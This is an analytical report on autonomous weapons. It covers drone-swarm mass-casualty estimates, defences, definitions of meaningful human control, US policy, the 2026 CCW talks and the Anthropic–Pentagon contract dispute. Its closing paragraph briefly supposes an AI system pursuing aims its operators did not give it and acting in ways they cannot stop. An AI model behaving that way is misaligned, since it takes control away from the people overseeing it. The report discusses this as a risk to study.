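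Russell answered in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, in an article that the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces in part. They wrote that an American company was already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small loitering munition that still needed a radio link, and that Islamic State had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, probably enough to buy millions of small autonomous weapons if the black market sold them. They also doubted that defences would arrive in time. Britain had every reason to find a defence during the Blitz, the German bombing of its cities in 1940 and 1941, yet after nine months its countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective.

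Although defences failed in the Blitz, it is a poor example of mass destruction. Germany flew about 40,000 sorties against major cities and killed roughly 40,000 civilians, or about one per sortie, even though nearly every bomber got through. Shelters, evacuation and bad aim saved far more people than guns did. The argument about Islamic State's budget depends on a black market that didn't exist. The group attacked troops with consumer drones, but never with anywhere near thousands at once.

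Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, predicted that non-state groups would carry out more drone attacks, at larger scales and with more autonomy, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction". So far he has been right. Mass production, however, has moved closer to what the film-makers envisaged. Alsaidi (2026), in *Armed drones pose growing threat to civilians worldwide*, reports estimates that Russia and Ukraine will each make about eight million small explosive drones this year. Both governments build them mainly to fight each other's armies, and people still pilot most of them.

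### What it would cost to kill everyone

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Turchin estimated the cost of killing everyone with drones like those in the film. He assumed that each drone could kill at most one person, rounded the world's population up to ten billion, and used the $30 price of the cheapest camera drones then on sale. The total was $300 billion, which he thought was too much even for a superpower. He estimated that a superpower would spend at most about $100 billion on such a weapon, so each drone could cost no more than about $10.

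This first model leaves out defences. If defenders stop a share *s* of the drones, the attacker needs 1/(1 − *s*) times as many. Stopping three in four therefore quadruples the attacker's cost.

| Share of drones stopped | Drones needed | Cost at $30 each | Price each within $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 billion | $300 billion | $10 |
| 75% | 40 billion | $1.2 trillion | $2.50 |
| 99% | 1 trillion | $30 trillion | $0.10 |

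Turchin estimated that making a thousand times as many drones would cut the cost of each by a factor of seven, to about $1.30. At that price, 40 billion drones would cost only $52 billion.

Eight years later, nothing like this has happened to the drones that armies use. They typically cost around $500 each, so ten billion would cost $5 trillion. Russia and Ukraine are expected to make 16 million a year between them, and at that rate making ten billion would take 625 years. The model also assumes that no two drones pursue the same person, which favours the attacker. If ten billion drones each chose one of ten billion people at random, about 37 per cent of the people would have no drone pursuing them.

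But an attack could be a catastrophe without killing everyone. The film's $25 million would buy 50,000 drones at $500 each. If they were used on a single city, and three in four failed while each of the others killed one person, 12,500 people would die. That is far fewer than half the people in a large city, but about four times the death toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Turchin named four conditions under which drones could become a global catastrophic risk:

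1. General AI arrives late compared with narrow AI and manufacturing, so that huge drone arsenals come first.
2. Drones cost less than $1 each.
3. Defences lag behind.
4. Countries adopt massed drones as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

The first condition looks less likely than it did in 2018, because general AI has advanced so quickly. The second is a factor of several hundred away from being met. Only the third is plausibly true today, and only in some places. No government has announced anything like the fourth.

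Turchin concluded that drones alone were unlikely to end humanity. He put the chance at about 1 per cent, which is a guess rather than a result of the model. He thought it much likelier that drones would contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. This worry is more plausible because nobody would have to build an arsenal for killing everyone. The countries at war would already have large stocks of drones for ordinary military reasons, and survivors of the other weapons would be less able to protect themselves or rebuild.

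### Why killing indiscriminately takes less AI

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, revived the film's argument in July with evidence from Ukraine. He starts from the difficulty of telling friend from foe, the main reason people still pilot most drones. An attacker who wants to kill civilians at random doesn't have this problem, because the drones only need to recognise a person, which is much easier than working out whose side the person is on. He therefore expects drones to be good enough for massacres well before they are good enough for most battles.

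I think there is no good answer to this part of the case. Frequent false alarms make a self-targeting drone nearly useless to an army fighting in a town full of its own citizens. That reassuring restraint doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to kill whoever is there, because mistaking a civilian for a soldier would not matter to them. The test near Bakhmut that Kokhanovskyy described relied on the same shortcut of treating everyone present as a target.

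Choussat's claim that the remaining work is mostly putting existing parts together is less convincing. Russia has a huge drone industry and years of practice, yet the experimental drones it sent to Zaporizhzhia were unreliable. Russell guessed in 2017 that a wartime crash programme could produce the film's weapon in under two years. Three years after the film, a commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* objected that nobody seemed to be openly developing such drones, and took this as a sign that they were not so easy to build or so useful. No country is known to have tried a crash programme, so Russell's estimate remains untested.

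Choussat says that drone strikes cause 80 per cent of casualties in Ukraine. *Stronger together* says only that small quadcopters cause most of them, but Fedorov's figure for Russian losses was even higher, so 80 per cent is believable. However, it describes soldiers at a front line where people are flying the drones. Choussat also says that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets. That figure includes drones that get lost, break down or lose their signal to jamming, as well as those that are intercepted. Software that needs no signal would avoid some of those losses, so the figure is a weak guide to how many autonomous drones would fail.

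The share is much lower among civilians in Ukraine. UN monitors counted 1,396 civilians killed there in the first half of 2026, and Teknisk Ukeblad's *FN melder om kraftig økning i sivile tap i Ukraina* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 418 of them, or 30 per cent, up by 200 deaths from a year earlier. In September, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026), short-range drones accounted for 562 of about 2,400 civilians killed or injured, while long-range missiles and drones accounted for more than half. In Sudan, drones caused nearly three-quarters of the 2,230 civilian deaths recorded this year, according to UN figures cited by Alsaidi. None of these counts separates autonomous drones from piloted ones, but there is no sign that autonomy played much part, and armies can already kill hundreds of civilians with drones that people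 control.

### How well defences could work

Defenders can jam drones, shoot them down, send other drones after them or keep them out with nets. Scharre thought the film's claim that no defense works was a farce, and said chicken wire would stop drones that small. Ukraine has since hung nets over long stretches of road and built interceptors that destroy many incoming drones.

Defending a whole city is much harder than protecting one building or road. Russell objected to Crowder that defensive drones would have to be in position almost everywhere an attack might come. Choussat raises the same objection to other defences, and adds that shooting over a crowded street endangers the people below. Turchin thought good protection was possible only for a few people and for a limited time.

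A city with 500 interceptors can stop at most 500 drones with them, so a percentage such as "three in four stopped" may not hold for a larger attack. Five hundred drones might be all that a terrorist group has, but only a tiny fraction of a large state's supply. Existing defences are therefore much better suited to likely attacks than to the one in the film.

Governments can also act before an attack begins. Police can infiltrate a group, customs officers can search cargo, and sellers can report suspicious orders. A plot involving thousands of drones needs workshops, money, suppliers and tests, and each of these gives the authorities a chance to discover it. Early detection probably protects cities better than any rooftop equipment, although it does nothing against a hostile government that builds drones in its own country.

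### Terrorists

Non-state groups already have armed drones. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) describes four simultaneous attacks by Islamic State's West African branch on Nigerian forces in October 2025, in which armed drones played a key role. *On the Horizon*, a counterterrorism analysis, forecasts a new surge in terrorist drone use as groups copy methods used in Ukraine. But War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* notes that such groups have rarely used drones in swarms so far, even though crowds would be very hard to defend.

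Reliable evidence is scarce, even about a well-known early case. In January 2018 rebels in Syria attacked a Russian air base with homemade drones. Scharre put the number at 13, Turchin at 31, and Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst writing for the Modern War Institute, at ten. Russia said it had defeated the attack, but a rebel group claimed to have destroyed an air-defence launcher worth $400 million.

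American police have become more worried this year. SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026) describes a September report in which the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank, compared complacency about drones with the "failure of imagination" before the 2001 attacks. New York's police log about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month. A dangerous drone would be hard to notice among so many others, but the figure is almost no help in estimating how many people want to use one as a weapon. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Counterterrorism expert warns alleged drone plot reflects emerging '3D security' threat* (2026) reports that police arrested two men in June over an alleged plot. This is better evidence of intent, though only to carry out a small attack.

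Sceptics reply that means of mass murder have long been available and few people use them. Driving a lorry into a crowd takes no engineering and very little preparation. People determined to kill strangers seldom have the skill and patience for a complicated weapon, and those who have both must involve others, which makes them easier to catch. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed fewer than 20 people.

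This is a strong reason to expect few attacks, but a weaker reason to expect small ones. A lorry attack usually ends with the driver dead or in custody, while someone using drones can stay far away and may be able to try again. Money also makes it easier to scale up a drone attack, since ten times as much buys ten times as many drones but doesn't recruit ten more people willing to die. Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, written for the film's sponsor, argues that once major armies make these weapons, the black market will soon have them. Whether that happens matters more than whether terrorists can build their own, because a group that could buy finished weapons would skip the engineering that most amateurs fail at.

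### States

Governments have the factories that terrorists lack, but most have little reason to build a weapon for killing civilians at random. Such a weapon would not help them take territory, and a strong enemy would retaliate. A country that wanted to devastate a city already has bombs and missiles. Russell told Breaking Defense that there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city than with robotic tanks, and that he worried instead about cheap weapons in large numbers.

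Choussat accepts that such drones would add little to the power of the United States or China. He expects weaker states to want them as a deterrent, because they could threaten an enemy's cities without nuclear material. That motive is plausible, and North Korea's nuclear programme shows how much a poor country will sacrifice for a deterrent. But a threat deters only if the enemy believes it, and a state would find it hard to show that an untested drone force could survive a first strike and then get past the enemy's defences. A state that gave some of its drones to an allied armed group would also risk punishment for whatever the group did with them.

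Repression at home may be a more realistic use. A government that attacks its own people controls the territory, faces no air defences and need not fear a counterattack on its cities. But it needs soldiers who will obey. In August 1991 Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Russell pointed out that autonomous weapons are immune to bribes and pleas for mercy. They would need to kill far fewer people than in Turchin's model to keep a hated government in power.

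### Comparison with other weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn proposed treating armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. He argued that enough of them could exceed any threshold for mass casualties, and that their software could not reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. The first reason is insufficient alone, since enough artillery shells would also exceed any threshold. It also requires Russell's point that a few people could use the whole arsenal. As evidence that numbers are easy to increase, Kallenborn cited Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But those were light shows, in which drones don't have to find targets or overcome defenses.

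The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Weapon | Scale | Control over the effects | Ease of acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | One can destroy a city | Attacker chooses the place, but fallout can spread | Very hard, even for most states |
| Chemical | Usually far smaller than nuclear | Poor, partly because of the weather | Possible for many states, hard for groups to use well |
| Biological | From almost nobody to millions | Very poor if the disease is contagious | Varies greatly, and reliable use is hard |
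| Massed autonomous drones | Depends on how many get through | Good over the place, poor over who dies there | Easy in dozens, hard in tens of thousands |

According to Asaro's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, two atomic bombs killed more than 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If three in four drones failed and each of the others killed one person, matching that toll would take 800,000 drones. No terrorist group could assemble that many. Russia makes that many in about five weeks at its expected rate of production, but it would still have to turn them into autonomous weapons and bring them within reach of a city.

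Choussat thinks drones would be attractive because attackers could control them. A contagious disease may spread to the attacker's own population, whereas drones could besiege one city and stay there. Kallenborn calls the same weapons inherently indiscriminate. The two claims are compatible, because an attacker could choose the city fairly precisely without knowing which of its inhabitants would die. Better recognition software would make the weapons less indiscriminate, but it would also let a government pick out an ethnic group or a list of opponents, as the film's attackers do.

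The main difference between drones and the other three is that drones use ordinary parts. Nuclear weapons need scarce material that inspectors can track, while shops everywhere sell the motors, cameras and chips used in drones. Choussat concludes that there is no obvious point at which to intervene. Russell draws a more hopeful lesson from chemical weapons, which are also fairly simple to make. Syria used some despite the treaty banning them, but he argues that the ban has stopped anyone from mass-producing them, partly because chemical companies have to check who is placing large orders. Similar checks on drone makers would not stop someone who wanted twenty drones, but they would have a better chance of stopping someone who wanted 50,000, because few civilian customers order that many.

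## What human control over a weapon requires

Checks on large drone orders would limit who can obtain autonomous weapons, but most of the rules that governments have debated concern armies that already have them, and how much control people must keep over a machine that chooses its own targets. Governments disagree about how much control is enough, though few openly argue for none. Some critics think that machines might kill fewer civilians with less human control.

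### The parts of meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group worried that someone could approve an attack without controlling it, for example by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, with no idea what the weapon will hit. The phrase still has no agreed definition, although diplomats use it constantly and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal to governments during the November talks, has it in the title.

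Most definitions of human control require knowledge, time, the power to stop the weapon, and limits on what it may do. The people using the weapon must know what is in the area and how the weapon behaves, including what it tends to mistake for a target. A crew that knows a town well but has tested its drone's software only over open fields doesn't know how the drone will behave in the town.

Operators also need time to use what they know. Someone who supervises forty drones and has two seconds to veto each attack will let most of the attacks go ahead. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, makes a veto even less likely. To stop a weapon, operators must be able to communicate with it and find out that something has gone wrong.

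Limits on the type of target, the area and the duration matter most when nobody can intervene. They work best together, because a time limit alone can still let a weapon strike anywhere in a large area. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 310 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 11,300 square kilometres.

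Strength in one part of human control can partly make up for weakness in another. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but it lands within a minute or two at a place that somebody chose. A cruise missile may fly for an hour, but usually towards a fixed building that planners have studied for weeks. An autonomous drone can combine the missile's long flight with a target that nobody has seen.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account in 2018. In their view, people control a machine if its behaviour responds to the reasons that matter to them, such as sparing civilians, and if someone involved understood what it could do and can answer for it. Because nobody has to hold a switch, this account suits silent weapons better than most definitions do, but it is much harder to check. An inspector can find out whether a drone has an abort function,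 but checking that its software responds to the right reasons would take thousands of tests, which an army would rarely let outsiders run.

### A drone out of contact for an hour

Suppose an army sends a drone across the front line for an hour to find and attack targets by itself, in an area where jamming blocks all radio. How much control people have over the drone depends heavily on where it goes and what kind of target it looks for. The table compares two invented missions.

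| Part of control | Military trucks in evacuated fields | Armed people in a half-inhabited town |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Good, if someone has looked recently | Poor, since residents move about all day |
| Time to decide | Plenty before launch | Plenty before launch |
| Power to stop | None, apart from a timer | None, apart from a timer |
| Limits | Tight on target, area and duration | Tight on area and duration, loose on target |

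Over the fields, the commander can predict fairly well what the drone will do, but a longer flight gives civilians more time to enter the area. If civilian vehicles stray into it at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 8 per cent during a ten-minute flight and 39 per cent during an hour-long flight. The commander could instead send six drones for ten minutes each and check the area before every launch. This would use more drones but restore much of the control lost with the radio link.

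In a town, limiting a drone to a set area and time does little good, because the people it should spare are inside that area the whole time. The software would have to tell a soldier from a policeman, or a rifle from a spade. Even perfect recognition of weapons would not be enough, because a soldier trying to surrender may still be holding one.

Anyone who treats the power to intervene as essential, as the Red Cross does, would reject both missions. This requirement seems too strict for a ten-minute flight over empty fields, where the commander's information will still be accurate when the drone strikes, but about right for an hour-long flight anywhere civilians might go.

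### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has long resisted "meaningful human control" as a standard. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that defines autonomous weapons, requires instead that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has formally defined the phrase. Just Security reports that American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that it was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgement varies with the circumstances. They had a point, since a warship's crew facing twenty missiles cannot consider each one the way a crew watching a single parked lorry can.

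A commander exercises judgment by deciding whether, when and where to launch the drone, and against what kind of target, while control, on most definitions, continues after launch. The hour-long mission over the fields could therefore meet the American standard without anyone being able to call the drone back. Even the mission over the town breaks no explicit rule about the amount of judgment, although a military lawyer ought to object to it for other reasons.

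The American phrase is weak because the officials who want a weapon also decide how much judgement is appropriate for it, and an outsider cannot show that they got it wrong. "Meaningful" is hardly more precise, as Just Security points out, but its supporters have at least tried to list what it requires, so an outsider could show that a government had not met those requirements.

### The law's demand for judgement

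The strongest legal argument for human control comes from rules that almost all states accept. Attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, they must also not launch an attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. The main treaty on the conduct of attacks also requires them to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

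Proportionality is the hardest of these for a machine. Suppose a military truck has stopped beside a bus. Software may be able to count the people in the bus, but whether destroying the truck justifies killing any of them depends on what the truck is carrying and what the army plans to do that night, and a drone cannot see either. Programmers could set a maximum number of civilian deaths for each type of target, but a truck's military value changes as the battle does. The duty to cancel an attack raises a further problem for silent weapons, because a commander who receives no information cannot learn of a reason to cancel.

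Critics of this argument reply that the law binds people but does not say when they must exercise their judgement. They say a commander who has made sure that an area contains only enemy vehicles has already weighed the harm to civilians. This answer is good for short missions over empty ground but gets weaker the longer the weapon is away. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, perhaps among houses. Nobody has judged whether to attack them there, because the commander considered only an attack on a formation in the open.

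### Who answers for a mistake

In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could be held responsible for the deaths that truly autonomous weapons cause, a problem known as the responsibility gap. He argued that fighting a war justly requires somebody to answer for each killing, and considered whether that could be the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers might have warned that the machine could make bad choices, and they cannot foresee everything it will do once it has learned from experience. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the victim, and the more freely the machine chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

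Sparrow's argument is about machines whose choices nobody could have predicted. The usual reply is that today's weapons are nowhere near that autonomous, and that an army can refuse to deploy any that are. A drone that searches for trucks is more like a dangerous dog than a soldier who makes his own decisions, and people routinely hold owners responsible for what a dog does after they let it loose. Similarly, a commander is reckless if he knows that a drone's software sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks and sends it over farmland anyway.

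That answers the moral question better than the practical one. Most war crimes require intent or something close to it, so a court would struggle to convict a commander who honestly trusted software that had passed its tests. Human errors also often end without a conviction. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the building for another. The US military disciplined 16 people and charged nobody with a crime. Autonomous weapons would widen this existing gap in accountability, particularly if the only record of why the machine fired was destroyed with it.

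Better records would help. In the swarm example, Just Security finds it unclear whether anyone could hold the officer who approved the original attack responsible for a later, unlawful one. A rule could settle this in advance by naming the officer who answers for everything the swarm does until it lands. That officer would then have a strong reason to ask how the software behaves when a formation scatters, though some would call the rule unfair.

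### The argument from dignity

Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons made no mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine that cannot understand what a life is worth should not decide to end one. A person killed because a sensor reading matched a profile has been treated as an object, and nobody has considered whether that person had to die.

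One objection to the dignity argument is that most weapons already kill without anyone weighing each victim's life. A bomber's crew does not consider the people below one by one, and a mine detonates without anyone considering the victim. A victim might also reasonably prefer a machine that kills fewer people to a soldier who understands the worth of the people he shoots. If autonomous weapons did prove safer for civilians, banning them for the sake of dignity would lead to more civilian deaths.

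The argument is stronger as an objection to using the weapons against people. People have banned other means of killing because they found them degrading, whether or not those means killed more people, and many countries gave up anti-personnel mines. A machine that targets people by their shape or body heat strikes many as worse than one that targets radars. But the line between targeting people and targeting equipment is blurred, since a drone that destroys a tank usually kills the crew as well.

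### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has made the best-known case that autonomous weapons could behave better than soldiers. He argues that soldiers commit many crimes out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, which machines don't feel. He adds that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is certain, while a frightened soldier might shoot first. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating them.

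Arkin also sketched how such a robot might work. Its targeting software would propose an attack, and a separate program, which he called an ethical governor, would check the proposal before the weapon could fire. The governor would block attacks on anything the rules protect. It would then estimate the harm to civilians, compare that harm with the importance people had assigned to the target, and look for a less harmful way to attack. Arkin did not say anyone had built a version fit for war, and he supported a pause on deployment until machines could outperform people.

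The program's rules work only if the information it receives is accurate. A rule against attacking ambulances won't protect one that the system misidentifies on camera as an army truck. Emotions also restrain soldiers, even though they can provoke them. Scharre, a former American soldier, has described hiding on an Afghan hillside in 2004 when a girl of five or six walked around his team, apparently reporting its position to Taliban fighters. He says that the law of war would have allowed the team to shoot her but that none of them considered it, whereas a machine that followed the law perfectly might have fired.

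Arkin's comparison of a machine with a frightened soldier also leaves out the option of combining them. An army could give the soldier the machine's sensors and let its software veto shots but not initiate them. An operator far from the fighting already has less to fear, and a program that warned when children were in view would help a person as much as a robot. This arrangement would bring most of the benefits Arkin describes and keep a person involved in the decision to fire. It fails only where the radio link fails, which is where armies most want autonomy.

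There is no public data on whether machines would spare more civilians. The few reported uses of self-targeting drones came with no reliable count of their errors. Arkin may be right about some missions, such as attacks on tanks in open country, and badly wrong about others.

### Ukraine's case from self-defence

Ukrainian supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the weapons are necessary. Russia invaded a country with far fewer people, it jams the drones on which Ukraine's defence depends, and it is testing self-targeting drones of its own. They say that if Ukraine holds back, its soldiers will die for a principle that Russia ignores. Any moral judgment of these weapons should take those soldiers' lives into account, and people can easily overlook them when the debate is about civilians.

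A country with a right to fight must still obey the law of war. That law applies equally to both sides, partly because nearly every government, including Russia's, says that it is defending itself, so an exemption for defenders would cover nearly everyone. Ukraine also has unusual reasons to want limits, since it is fighting mostly on its own land, where a faulty drone might kill its own citizens and troops.

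Still, this is a serious argument against any rule that would bind Ukraine but not Russia. In 2025 Ukraine suspended its obligations under the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it. They had kept this humanitarian rule for years but gave it up because of the threat from Russia. A rule on autonomous weapons would probably last longer if it allowed the uses that matter most to a defender, such as interceptors and drones that attack vehicles at the front.

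### The American rules

Directive 3000.09 began as a safety policy. The 2012 version, as quoted by FAS, an American science-policy group, aimed to reduce failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". The listed causes of failure included human error, coding errors, lost communications and enemy hacking. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official account, reports that the core of the directive stayed the same in the 2023 revision.

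The directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, training for operators, and controls they can readily understand. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or request instructions from the operator. A drone with no radio link cannot request instructions, so its designers would have to make it break off. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before the armed forces field them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this in an emergency. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the revision set up a working group to help with these reviews.

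Some American projects, such as a plan for armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually produce offensive weapons that choose their own targets, according to Just Security. Some existing machines can already do more than policy allows. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, but a change of policy could remove that operator without any new engineering.

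Such a change may be coming. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The deadline fell in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the use of AI, but it also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That definition would rule out a drone that nobody can watch or recall if it applies to each flight, but it would rule out almost nothing if it applies to the software in general, since engineers can always correct a program after a flight has gone wrong.

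The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to be more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the annual defence policy bill, which it finished in June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists what a weapon needs:

- a way for people to supervise it and to intervene or end its attack
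- a fail-safe that lets them take manual control
- enough data for the people monitoring it
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

This is close to a definition of meaningful human control, and the committee behind it also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would create a register of failures and near misses and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft's effect on the drone over the fields would depend largely on whether a weapon satisfies the list just by having a radio receiver, or whether the receiver must also be able to pick up a signal where the drone is flying.

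### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricting the rest. The first ban would cover weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which could include weapons with software that keeps learning after testing. The second would cover weapons designed or used to attack people. For all other autonomous weapons, states would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They would also keep these weapons away from civilians and ensure that people could supervise them and switch them off in time.

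These rules closely match the parts of human control and permit most existing defences. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would remain legal. The Harpy would also remain legal if its users kept it away from civilians and could supervise it, though an older model that flies without contact might not meet the supervision condition. The drone over the town would be illegal on two grounds, and the drone over the fields only because nobody could deactivate it.

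The ban on attacking people would be the hardest part to enforce. A drone that can recognise a truck may need only a software update to recognise a person, so the rule would depend on armies' orders and training. But armies already follow many such rules, including the one against shooting prisoners, and a clear ban would at least prevent a government from openly buying or advertising these weapons.

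### The November 2026 conference

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General set 2026 as the target for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments had a chance to start on one at the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject three weeks earlier. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft treaty by 2027. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 2028 as a compromise.

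The conference agreed to much less. The legal news site Jurist reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide only after that whether it should be legally binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules at once.

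Løvold, who supports a treaty, followed the changes to the text through the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The consensus rule still applies, so Russia could also block a binding result in 2028.

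Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections. It also cited its 2024 paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence needs. Its delegates reportedly told others that they had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The legal argument doesn't explain this position very well, because by the Thursday the draft mostly proposed to clarify or codify existing law. A government that already accepts that law should have had little reason to oppose this. Russia more likely wanted to avoid detailed rules that others could accuse it of breaking.

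The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. It has argued for years that existing law is enough and that an early ban could stop armies from developing weapons that would spare civilians. Arkin makes the same argument about sparing civilians, and its weakness is that it relies on benefits nobody has yet measured. It is also a stronger argument against a broad ban than against negotiating at all, since negotiators could write exceptions for weapons that prove safer.

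Jurist describes 98 states as supporting a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons or being open to negotiating one, while the campaign Stop Killer Robots counts them all as supporters in its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Either way they are a large group, given that the CCW has 128 members. They could write a treaty outside the CCW without the countries that object, as supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them might still put pressure on companies and smaller armies, but it would not bind the governments with some of the largest programmes.

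### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in the United States has raised the question of whether a company may set the standard when governments have not. Anthropic let the military use its Claude models but kept contract terms prohibiting their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for what it called "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, but it refused.

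On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the Pentagon's reasons, drawing on the court's opinion. Officials cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to change how its models behave. They also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made them doubt that the software would keep working when they needed it. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

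Two courts have reached different results under two different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one of two designations of Anthropic as a risk. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* presents that ruling as a finding of retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that motive did not matter under the law. Because each new version of Claude reflects Anthropic's training choices, the company could limit what the Pentagon's software would do even without a switch. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law to cover sabotage and deception, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract.

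On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the September ruling stands and the Pentagon can exclude Claude.

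The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over who may forbid a weapon that is not publicly known to exist. The Pentagon has good arguments for its position. Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. Anthropic had also loosened its terms for national security work before, and a limit that a company can change at will is a weak safeguard. But if Anthropic was unwilling, the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. Henderson warned that any replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

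In June the White House adopted much of the Pentagon's position as policy. Its memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

A contract that allows "any lawful use" lets the Pentagon set most of the standard, because no federal law specifically bans fully autonomous weapons and the main American rules about them are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. If Congress enacted the Senate committee's draft, a weapon that nobody could supervise or stop might no longer count as a lawful use, whatever the contract said.

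## How control over autonomous weapons can be lost

Rules on supervision do not guarantee that people stay in control. Loss of control means a weapon or AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop in time. The weapon may malfunction or meet conditions its makers never planned for. People may keep the formal power to stop it but no longer check what it does. An enemy may deceive it or take it over. An AI may also pursue an aim its operators did not give it, though this possibility has the least evidence in the case of weapons.

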